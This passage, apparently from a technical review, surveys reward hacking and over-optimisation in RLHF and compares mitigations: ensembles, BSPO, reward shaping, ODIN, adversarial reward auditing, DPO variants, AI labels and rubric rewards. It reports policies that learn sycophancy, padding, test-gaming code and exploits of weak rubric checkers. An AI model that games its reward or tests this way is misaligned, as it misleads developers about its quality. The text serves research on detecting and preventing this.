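|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $50,000 | 3.03 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | $500,000 | 3.39 | 1.12 |
| 1,000,000 | $5 million | 3.72 | 1.22 |
| 10,000,000 | $50 million | 4.01 | 1.32 |

Doubling the term from its value at 10,000 comparisons would take 10^16 comparisons, far more than anyone could collect. Each tenfold increase in data raises the suggested KL budget by only ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

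A 12% rise in this term may not mean a 12% rise in the gain, because the fitted lines also include a constant. If ln M fits better, the first step up multiplies the term by 1.25 instead of 1.12. Either way, the extra gain per dollar shrinks quickly.

The law applies to comparisons chosen in advance, without knowledge of which responses are good. Aouad and colleagues leave open what happens when a developer chooses new comparisons based on earlier ones. A developer with 10,000 comparisons and another $450,000 might therefore do better to buy the next 90,000 in several rounds, using responses from the latest policy each time, than all at once. The developer could also spend some of the money on a larger reward model, which raised the peak in Gao and colleagues' experiments without new human labels, or on training methods that treat uncertain scores with caution.

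## Ways to make a learned reward harder to exploit

A reward model gives an unfamiliar response a single score, with no indication that the score may be unreliable. One way to detect unreliable scores is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and check where their scores differ.

### Combining several scores

Coste and colleagues used ensembles of five reward models, trained on the same comparisons but with different random seeds. They combined the five scores in three ways:

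- **Mean:** the average score.
- **Worst case:** the lowest score.
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** the average minus λ times the variance of the five scores, where λ sets how much disagreement counts against a response.

In this invented example, λ is 0.5, and one of the five models badly overrates a flawed summary.

| | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound summary | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
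| Flawed summary | 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 4.0 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

The flawed summary still has the higher mean score. Worst-case scoring avoids this if at least one model doesn't overrate the response, but it also penalises a good response that a single model underrates.

With best-of-n sampling, all three methods beat a single reward model. Their final gold scores were up to about 30% higher with clean labels and 75% higher with a quarter of the labels reversed. The two cautious methods showed no over-optimisation with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, but taking the mean did lead to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy.

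With PPO, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without a notable loss of quality, whereas a single reward model had needed a weight of 0.2. The five models' scores also diverged during training. With noisy labels, the variance between their scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO used the mean, but only about 20% when it used uncertainty weighting. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean was exploiting individual models' errors.

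The gains from using an ensemble of reward models added to those from larger reward models and more data. An ensemble of four did about as well as one of five, but an ensemble of three did noticeably worse. Fine-tuning a few more copies of an existing model takes little compute compared with pretraining a larger one, but every copy has to score every response. Keeping four extra 7-billion-parameter reward models in memory would add 56 GB to the 280 GB that PPO already needs.

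### When every model makes the same mistake

Coste and colleagues took their labels from a gold model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human comparisons and reached a less encouraging conclusion. The team, at Google, pretrained five T5 models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, to compare *fine-tune ensembles*, whose members share one pretrained model, with *pretrain ensembles*, whose members come from different ones.

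All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, but two models with different pretraining gave their top score to different responses, out of 16, more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining tended to overrate each other's top-scoring responses.

Pretrain ensembles, which combine reward models built on separately pretrained language models, worked best. With best-of-n on Reddit summaries, single 3-billion-parameter reward models achieved an average win rate of 85.3% over the supervised model, compared with 87.3% for a fine-tune ensemble and 90% for a pretrain ensemble, as judged by a larger reward model. With PPO, over-optimisation was most common with single reward models and rarest with pretrain ensembles. But few developers can afford to pretrain five language models just to get a more varied ensemble.

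Even the pretrain ensembles left several kinds of reward hacking in place:

- Assistants trained for helpfulness wrote about half their answers as lists, although only about 8% of the responses in the preference data, preferred or rejected, were lists.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long and copied much longer stretches of the original post.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that gives no figures can't get one wrong.

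In each case, every reward model in the ensemble gave higher scores to responses with the same habit, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the line between preferred and rejected responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where every model may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Averaging reward models can't remove an error they all share. Suppose each model's error has a variance of 1, and half of that comes from a shared error. Averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy approaches the best one for the models' average reward, including any bias they share.

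Ensembles also need a common scale for their scores, because each model can add an arbitrary constant to all its scores for a prompt, which would make the lowest of five scores meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

### Stopping early and capping the score

Developers can also keep a single reward model and limit how far the policy optimises it. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping early. Both methods require knowing roughly where true quality peaks. Developers can find this directly by collecting new human ratings throughout training and stopping when they fall, but repeated ratings are expensive.

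Stopping early is harder when the reward combines several scores, because each can stop being useful at a different time. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) studied this with GPT-2 and everyday dialogue. One reward measured a reply's word overlap with a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same purpose, such as asking a question. The paper calls the value beyond which increasing a reward lowers quality its *proxy point*. When the two rewards were combined, their best values differed from the proxy points found for each reward alone.

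Their most successful method kept the policy as close as possible to the original model while making both rewards hit their proxy points. The weight on each reward rose when its score was too low and fell, sometimes below zero, when its score was too high. This method worked better than PPO with fixed weights and stayed more stable when training ran three times as long. Setting the proxy points 10% too high or too low made the results worse.

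Finding the targets took ten runs, as many as the researchers allowed for tuning ordinary PPO. A second version searched for them within a single run of twice the usual length. Both versions needed repeated access to the measure of true quality. In this experiment, that measure was an average of other automatic measures of wording and variety, so the experiment tested neither human judgment nor a reward model trained on comparisons.

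*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later tested the method with reward models trained on comparisons. The method held the proxy reward near its target, but the gold score kept changing. A policy's outputs can change while their proxy reward stays the same, so capping that reward doesn't guarantee stable quality.

### Staying within familiar text

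A KL penalty measures distance from the reference policy, but the reward model may be reliable on some distant responses and unreliable on some nearby ones. Dai and colleagues' method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), therefore penalises text that is unlike the reward model's training data.

One method adds a second output to the reward model that predicts the next token in the responses the reward model was trained on. If the policy chooses a token to which this output assigns almost no probability, the critic learns to give that choice the lowest possible value. Other tokens keep their normal values. The method penalizes unfamiliar tokens because the reward model is less reliable on them. It agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving only familiar tokens, but on 58.1% of those involving unfamiliar ones.

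Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of three sizes and scored its outputs with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. With BSPO, the gold score kept rising at every reward model size. Most of the alternatives, including a KL penalty and ensembles of four reward models, led to over-optimisation. A further test used a language model to imitate human judges.

BSPO can't correct a bias that the reward model learned on familiar text, such as a preference for long-winded answers, which may contain only ordinary tokens. The method may also work poorly on prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data, because no response to them is familiar.

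*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to give low scores to the responses that best-of-n sampling would pick, while still predicting which responses labelers preferred. Lowering a response's high score makes these predictions worse if the labelers' comparisons support that score, but has little effect otherwise.

### Bounding the reward

Reward shaping changes the reward model's scores before the policy learns from them. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes a method that replaces each score with the probability, under the Bradley–Terry formula, that the response would beat a reference response to the same prompt. This keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however high the original score.

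If the reference response scores 1, for example, a response with the same score earns a reward of 0.50, and one that scores 3 earns 0.88. Raising the score from 6 to 11 adds less than 0.01 to the reward, so the policy gains almost nothing from pushing scores to extremes. Subtracting the reference score also removes any constant the reward model adds to all scores for that prompt.

Bounding the reward rules out the catastrophic failure that Kwa and colleagues described, in which a policy gains a large average reward from rare but enormous errors in the reward. A response that the policy produces once in 100,000 samples can add at most 0.00001 to the average. The method needs no new labels or models, only reference responses and their scores.

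Reward shaping preserves the order of responses to a prompt, so it doesn't correct a reward model that ranks a padded answer above a concise one, and it doesn't change which response best-of-n picks. It can also slow learning, because good responses end up with nearly equal rewards. GRPO usually divides by the group's standard deviation, which would spread those rewards out again and undo part of the protection.

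### Separating length from quality

Length is the best-known feature that reward models overvalue, so some defences target it directly. ODIN, a method from 2024, trains a reward model with two heads. One learns the part of people's preferences that correlates with length, and the other learns the rest. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy with the other one. This method adds almost no computation.

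Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested ODIN in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary PPO increased the average summary length from 142 tokens to 341, while the average with ODIN was 192. GPT-4o preferred the summaries produced with ODIN to those from the supervised model 62.4% of the time, compared with 56.2% for ordinary PPO.

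ODIN also reduced sycophancy on a separate test, from 67.6% to 48.4%, although it was not designed to. But helpfulness fell from 79.2 to 67.2, so some of that reduction may have come from weaker optimisation in general. To remove a bias this way, a developer must also know about it beforehand and be able to measure it, which is harder for flattery than for length. A reward model that ignores length completely could also undervalue answers that are long because they are informative.

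### Updating the reward model during training

The most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model on them. Anthropic did this for its early assistant (Bai et al., 2022), and Meta did it for Llama 2.

Bai and colleagues checked for over-optimisation, as Eisenstein and colleagues recount, by training two reward models on separate parts of the preference data. They used one to train the policy and the other to evaluate it. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. This check needs no new labels, but it leaves fewer comparisons for training each reward model. The gap probably understated the over-optimisation, because both models had the same pretraining and may have shared some errors.

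Later experiments by Wolf and colleagues support retraining, especially when developers keep the old comparisons and restart the policy. But developers have to pay for new labels in each round. They can save money by reusing old comparisons and giving more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to write, but this can't help with behavior that doesn't appear in the old data.

R2M, a method from Huang and colleagues, updates the reward model at every training step without new human labels. It gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states. It takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt, treats the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trains a small part of the reward model on the pair. An extra loss term keeps the scores from bunching together.

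R2M raised the win rate over ordinary RLOO by 5.2 to 8.0 points on a chat benchmark and by 6.3 points on Reddit summaries. After a correction for length, the chat gain was 2.9 to 6.1 points. R2M added little computation because most of the reward model stayed frozen.

However, the new pairs add no information about what people want. If the reward model overrates apologies, it will label the apologetic response as better and then be trained on that error. R2M may help a reward model adapt to changes in the policy's writing, but it can't replace human comparisons when the reward model is wrong about quality.

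### Ignoring fragile scores

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes SignCert-PO, which compares each response's score with its group's average, as GRPO does. An error that puts a response on the wrong side of that average pushes the policy in the wrong direction, so the method looks for scores that a small change to the reward model would move across the average.

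If the weights in the reward model's head change by a distance of δ, a response's advantage changes by at most δ times the distance between its hidden state and the group's average hidden state. The smallest change that can reverse the advantage is therefore:

radius = size of the advantage / distance from the group's average hidden state

SignCert-PO then multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/radius, where ε is the size of error to guard against. Suppose two responses are both at a distance of 4 from the average, with advantages of 1.0 and 0.2. Their radii are 0.25 and 0.05. If ε is 0.1, the first advantage shrinks to 0.6 and the second becomes −0.2, so training makes the second response less likely. The method sets ε so that a chosen share of the advantages in each batch change sign in this way, and one set of runs used 40%.

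Ono and colleagues compared the method with several others, including Dr.GRPO and AdvPO. Dr.GRPO is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. AdvPO estimates uncertainty from the reward model's hidden states and training data, then optimises a pessimistic version of the reward. The table shows how often a gold model preferred each policy's responses to human-written summaries or to the reference answers in *AlpacaFarm*.

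| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | *AlpacaFarm*, Qwen 1.5B | Seconds per step, Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 15.7% | 27.3% | 35.6% | 37.8% | |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 7.54 |
| Uncertainty-weighted ensemble | 6.1% | 59.6% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 7.48 |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 9.92 |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 10.93 |
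| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 7.47 |

SignCert-PO did best in three of these four tests and added almost no time. Its advantage was largest with the smallest model and the fewest comparisons. In the Pythia 1B runs, its final gold score was higher than the peak Dr.GRPO reached before declining, so even stopping Dr.GRPO at the best moment would not have matched it. SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty, because the gold score collapsed when the penalty was very weak.

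The older methods performed worse here than in the studies that introduced them. The ensemble made the smallest policy worse than the supervised model, and BSPO's results ranged from the best to the worst. The ensemble used three smaller reward models instead of Coste and colleagues' five, to keep the total size comparable, and some results for both methods come from a single run. Still, a developer should test either method in a new setting before relying on it there.

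### Reducing reliance on irrelevant features

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) redesign the reward model's head in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. The new head describes each response with a list of non-negative factors and multiplies them by weights that are the same for all responses. Training pushes most of the factors and weights towards zero. If the weight on a length factor falls to zero, for example, a response's length adds nothing to its reward. The model also treats factors and weights as probability distributions instead of exact values, to allow for uncertainty.

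One test of a 2-billion-parameter version used pairs in which the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted. An ordinary reward model picked the better response only 33.6% of the time, worse than guessing, and its scores correlated with length at 0.49. The new design reduced that correlation to 0.12 without any labels for length. Trained on 1,000 comparisons, it also matched the RewardBench accuracy of an ordinary model trained on 20,000, so the savings on labelling could exceed the added computing cost of the larger head.

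### Training a model to find the flaws

Beigi and colleagues search for exploits before the main training run. Their method, adversarial reward auditing (ARA), first trains a policy called the Hacker to get high scores from a frozen reward model. A small network called the Auditor learns to recognise the Hacker's exploits from the reward model's internal activations, and the Hacker receives less reward when the Auditor detects one.

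Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses may be good, so the Auditor uses as examples of exploitation only those that score well above the preferred response in the training data and differ from the rejected response in a different way than the preferred one does.

During the main run, the method multiplies each reward by the Auditor's estimated probability that the response is genuine, raised to an adjustable power. With a power of 1, a response that scores 5 but has an estimated 10% chance of being genuine earns 0.5. The reward scale's zero point matters because multiplying a score of −5 by 0.1 would raise it to −0.5 and reward the suspected exploit.

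These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Method | Sycophancy | Summary length (tokens) | Programs that game the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% |
| PPO with averaged ensemble | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| PPO with reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
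| ARA | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

ARA kept nearly all of PPO's helpfulness, scoring 78.6 against 79.2. The retrained reward model used the same Hacker's responses but did worse, so the Auditor itself seems to help. Training the Hacker requires a second reinforcement learning run, which could roughly double the compute for that stage if the two runs are similar in length.

Exploits also spread between tasks. A Hacker trained only to game programming tests became 22.5% more sycophantic, although it wasn't rewarded for sycophancy. An Auditor trained on one task also helped suppress exploits in others. This approach may therefore help with flaws that developers haven't thought of, but the Auditor still depends on what the Hacker finds.

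### Who judged the results

The 2026 studies differ in how they measured quality, and only one of the four reports a direct human comparison among its main results.

| Method | Policies | Measure of quality |
|---|---|---|
| R2M | Llama 8B and Qwen 3B for chat, a 2.8B model for summaries | Language-model judges |
| SignCert-PO | 1B to 3B, with one larger test | A larger reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano |
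| Bayesian non-negative reward model | Two 8B Llama models | Benchmarks, GPT-4.1 and two human experts |
| ARA | Three models of 7B to 8B | Automatic measures and GPT-4 models |

The choice of judge can hide reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues first judged results with a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones. When they switched to PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen that data, they found more reward hacking. Ono and colleagues used the gold model both to label the training comparisons and to judge the results. They also used its judgments to choose the settings for every method, which a developer without a gold model couldn't do.

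In Duan and colleagues' small human test, two experts compared 50 pairs of responses without knowing which model had written which. On average, they preferred the new policy 51% of the time and the original Llama model 31% of the time, and called the rest ties. One expert chose the new policy in 26 pairs and the original model in 21, a difference that could easily be chance. The other chose the new policy in 25 and the original model in 10. Because the test didn't include a policy trained with an ordinary reward model, it suggests that the whole training process helped but can't show that the new reward model was the reason.

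## Replacing the human-trained reward model: direct methods, AI labels and rubrics

Developers can also replace a reward model trained on human comparisons by training the policy directly on those comparisons, having a language model make the comparisons, or having a language model check each response against written criteria. Each approach needs fewer human labels, less computing or both, but policies still over-optimise under all three.

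### Deriving DPO

DPO starts from the best policy under the RLHF objective, which multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(reward / β) and divides by Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

reward = β × ln(best policy's probability / reference probability) + β × ln(Z)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels and nobody has to calculate it. Putting the policy in training in place of the best policy leaves:

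score = β × ln(policy's probability / reference probability)

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^−(score of preferred response − score of rejected response)))

This is the ordinary reward model loss, except that the scores come from the policy's own probabilities.

At the start of training, the policy matches the reference policy, so both scores are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the preferred summary and halves that of the rejected one. The gap between their scores is then 0.1 × ln(4) ≈ 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% predicted probability that the labeler prefers that summary. To reach that gap, the preferred summary must become about 22,000 (e^10) times as likely relative to the rejected one as it was at the start. With a β of 0.5, the factor is only 7.4. A smaller β therefore lets the policy drift further from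 the reference, as in PPO.

DPO trains one model and keeps one frozen copy of it, so it needs about 20 bytes of memory per parameter, compared with 40 for PPO with four equally large models. DPO also doesn't need to generate responses during training. But it doesn't reduce labelling costs, because it is trained on the same kind of comparisons as a reward model.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

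Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the familiar rise and fall in quality with DPO. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summary comparisons, using seven values of β. They also tested IPO and SLiC, two related methods that apply different loss functions to the same gap in scores. They measured quality as the share of each policy's summaries that GPT-4 judged better than the human-written ones.

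As KL divergence grew, win rates generally rose and then fell. With a small β, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO policies declined less, and the largest showed little or no decline. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between preferred and rejected responses widens, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap, which puts less pressure on the policy to keep changing.

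Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of KL divergence did about as well, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the curve's general shape than for the exact formula.

Correcting for length changed how win rate varied with KL divergence, but the policies still over-optimised. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy on comparisons had a clear relationship with win rate, so both were poor guides to when to stop training.

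In classic RLHF, the policy finds responses that the reward model overrates. DPO doesn't score new responses during training, so the policy's decline must have another cause. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the DPO loss depends only on responses in the dataset and doesn't control how the remaining probability is spread over other responses.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. One labeler prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. If the reference policy writes A and B equally often, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also writes them equally often. A policy that writes A and B 1% of the time each and C the other 98% therefore has the same loss as one that writes A and B half the time each, even if C is nonsense.

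In a test of this on a tiny artificial task with a single comparison, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while both of the compared sequences became less likely. But a fall in the probability of preferred responses isn't always a bad sign. In the summary experiments, win rates at first improved as that probability fell.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trace over-optimization to DPO's built-in penalty for drifting from the reference policy. The penalty behaves like a KL penalty while the two policies are close. But it applies only to responses in the dataset, so it constrains the policy less as the policy starts to generate other responses.

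Nguyen and colleagues' remedy gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to write. If the policy has become twice as likely to write one response and 1.5 times as likely to write the other, the pair's loss is multiplied by three. A cap on the weights stops a few pairs from dominating. They report that this reduces over-optimisation, especially when β is small, with little extra computation. Reweighting can't supply judgments of responses that nobody has compared.

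A developer could instead collect new responses from the policy during training, but this gives up much of DPO's simplicity and doesn't fully solve the problem. Raychev and colleagues trained story-writing policies on fresh responses with an online form of DPO, and some of the policies still declined after a peak.

### Labels from a language model

AI feedback keeps the reward model but uses a large language model instead of people to make the comparisons. Lee and colleagues gave PaLM 2 L a Reddit post and two summaries, and asked it to explain which was better. They then measured the probabilities it assigned to answering "1" and "2", and trained the reward model to predict those probabilities, such as 0.6 and 0.4, rather than only which summary was preferred.

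They estimated the price of such a label from GPT-4's 2023 rates. Each label took two queries, and each query had about 830 tokens of input and 61 of output:

2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 ≈ $0.06

That is about an eleventh of their $0.67 estimate for a human label. In January 2025, Lambert wrote on Interconnects that AI feedback cost less than $0.01 per sample. At his prices, 100,000 AI labels would cost less than $1,000, and the same number of human labels would cost at least $500,000.

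Lee and colleagues also trained small PaLM 2 policies with each kind of label and asked people to judge the results.

| Human judgment | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate over supervised model | 71% | 73% |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful replies: win rate over supervised model | 63% | 64% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Replies rated harmless (supervised model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

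In direct comparisons of summaries and helpful replies, people had no significant preference between the policy trained with AI labels and the one trained with human labels. However, the reward model trained on AI labels was less accurate. On summaries, it agreed with human choices 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels. Combining the two kinds of label did not improve on human labels alone.

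These results are strong for such a cheap method, but the policies were small and the tasks fairly simple. The study also makes the labelling model look slightly better than it was. PaLM 2 L agreed with people on 78% of summary pairs, which the researchers compared with the 73–77% agreement among people in the original project. But they tested the model only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident, which are probably easier.

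### What AI judges get wrong

A language model's choice between two responses can depend on their order. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, usually the first. The smallest version did so in 56% of cases, almost always choosing the second. The researchers averaged the results from both orders to counter this bias, so each label took two queries.

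Averaging doesn't correct mistakes about content. In one example, a man worries about a girlfriend who has not yet started college, and one summary mentions her "lack of college graduation". The labelling model rejected that summary, partly on the mistaken grounds that the summary said she had graduated.

Such errors can repeat across thousands of labels because one model produces all the labels. Lee and colleagues warn that a policy may pick up the labelling model's biases and amplify them. They recommend treating trained human experts as the standard in fields such as medicine and law.

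AI labels are cheap enough to collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes, but they don't prevent over-optimisation. The labels in Gao and colleagues' experiment also came from a model, and the gold score still rose and then fell. In Lee and colleagues' study, policies trained on either AI or human labels often added stray full stops or spaces to the ends of summaries. The researchers suspected reward hacking and removed these characters before showing the summaries to people.

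A developer can also skip the reward model and have a language model score each response from 1 to 10 during training, which avoids the problem of a reward model going out of date. People preferred summaries from a policy trained this way 60% of the time over those from a policy whose reward model had learned from a labelling model of the same size, or 56% after correcting for length. A rubric can also list the criteria for a good response, which a single overall score leaves to the scoring model.

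### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. A language model, here called the checker, decides whether a response meets each criterion. The reward is the weight earned divided by the total weight. Some rubrics also include negative criteria, which describe faults, and a response earns their weight by avoiding those faults.

A rubric for summarising the post about the first date might look like this:

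| Criterion | Weight | Checker's finding | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions that it is his first date | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Explains that he wants tips | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Mentions the cycling | 2 | No | 0 |
| Adds a claim that is not in the post | −4 | No | 4 |

The summary earns 12 of 14 points, for a reward of 0.86. If it had contained an invented detail, it would have earned 8 points, for a reward of 0.57.

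Rubrics remove the need for pairwise comparisons and for training a reward model, and they show which criteria a response failed. But a person or a model has to write the criteria. Physicians wrote those in HealthBench, a test of health conversations, and language models wrote those in RubricHub, a large training collection. Criteria from a language model are cheaper but can be wrong. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *ImpossibleRubrics* that an attacking model could exploit such rubrics on 8–26% of 150 questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. The measured rate depended heavily on which model verified the answers.

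The checker also has to read every response during training, so developers have a reason to choose a cheap one. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists prices of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for GPT-4o-mini, and $3 and $15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Suppose a run produces 600,000 responses, and each check reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500. The checking would cost $360 with GPT-4o-mini and $8,100 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

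### Exploiting a weak checker

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how a weak checker can affect training in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the checker. Three leading models from different companies then checked the same responses against the same rubrics.

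Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the checker had newly begun to credit and counted a credit as wrong if all three reference models rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the share of wrong credits rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak checker at about the same rate as the smaller policy.

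The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size:

- The response met only part of a criterion. For example, a summary might mention the first date when the criterion also asks for the day.
- The checker inferred something that the response did not state.
- The response covered the right general topic but did not make the required point.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the different types occurred in nearly the same proportions. A stronger checker therefore makes fewer mistakes, but of the same kinds.

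Yang and colleagues saw the same divergence on new questions. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the checker and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. By the end of training, the gap had widened from 29 points to 44. GPT-4o-mini almost never withheld credit that the gold judge would have given. Nearly all its errors favoured the policy, so adding up more criteria did not cancel them out.

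Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to choose a stopping point without a stronger judge. They have the policy write a response with the rubric in view, then compare the probability it assigns to that response with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities are, the more the policy has absorbed the rubric's criteria. In all four runs, the probabilities were closest within 100 steps of the peak in the reference models' score. The weak checkers' scores did not reflect the decline after that peak and were still at or near their highest at the end of training.

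### Exploiting an incomplete rubric

Even a perfect checker can't penalise a fault that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference models compare the original model with the medical policy trained using the strong checker. The reference models chose the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% without it.

On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained about 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness. The policy had learned to include more of the content the rubrics rewarded, along with a lot of unwanted material.

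The rubrics encouraged this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, disclaimer or type of formatting, and less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or other faults. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of criteria it met for avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the researchers did not retrain the policy with better-balanced rubrics.

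The result also shows why another rubric is a poor test of this problem. The same policy's HealthBench scores kept improving until the end of training, but about three-quarters of HealthBench's weight is also on criteria that reward an answer for including something.

### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) try to fix the imbalance with a reward called FORK. It combines coverage (the usual rubric score) with precision (the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct).

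To judge whether a sentence is necessary, the method gives each criterion one unit of credit and divides it among the sentences that address it, so if four sentences make the same point, each gets a quarter. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit across all criteria reaches a threshold, which a language model sets for each response. The model also checks each sentence for factual errors.

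The reward is the harmonic mean of coverage and precision, which is low if either is low. An answer with coverage of 0.8 and precision of 0.2 gets 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.32, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5. Padding an answer to meet one more criterion can therefore lower its reward.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on RubricHub's medical questions with several rewards. GPT-5.4 then compared each policy with the original model without seeing the rubrics.

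| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate over original model | Length relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | | 1.0 |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| Coverage, with two general criteria against padding and errors | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 |
| Coverage, with new criteria added at every step | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 3.6 |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 1.5 |
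| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

The policy trained only for coverage met many more criteria than the original model, yet it lost almost every comparison. Adding a criterion against padding barely helped, perhaps because it was one criterion among many and the policy could make up for failing it by meeting others.

FORK reversed the result but slightly reduced coverage. A version that gave coverage slightly more weight matched the standard reward's coverage, at 35.8%, and kept precision at 49.0%. But much of the improvement in win rate doesn't depend on FORK's details. Rewarding the policy when a judge who considered coverage, necessity and correctness preferred its answer to the original model's did nearly as well. FORK's clearer advantage over that approach was covering more of the criteria. The study included no human judges.

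### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues' remedy is rubric dropout, which ignores a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step. A policy that has learned to satisfy "well organised" with a stock set of headings gets no reward for those headings when that criterion is dropped. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The change needs no extra calls to the checker.

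The gains were largest for the 8-billion-parameter model on science questions. Over the last 200 of 600 steps, its average gold score was 50.4% without dropout and 57.4% with half the criteria dropped. On medical questions, the scores were 28.2% and 30.1%. Dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too few remained to cover what makes an answer good.

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 to 18.0 points with it. The peaks were similar, so a developer who could stop training at the peak would gain little from dropout. It is more useful to someone who lacks the resources to look for the peak. Each result comes from a single training run.

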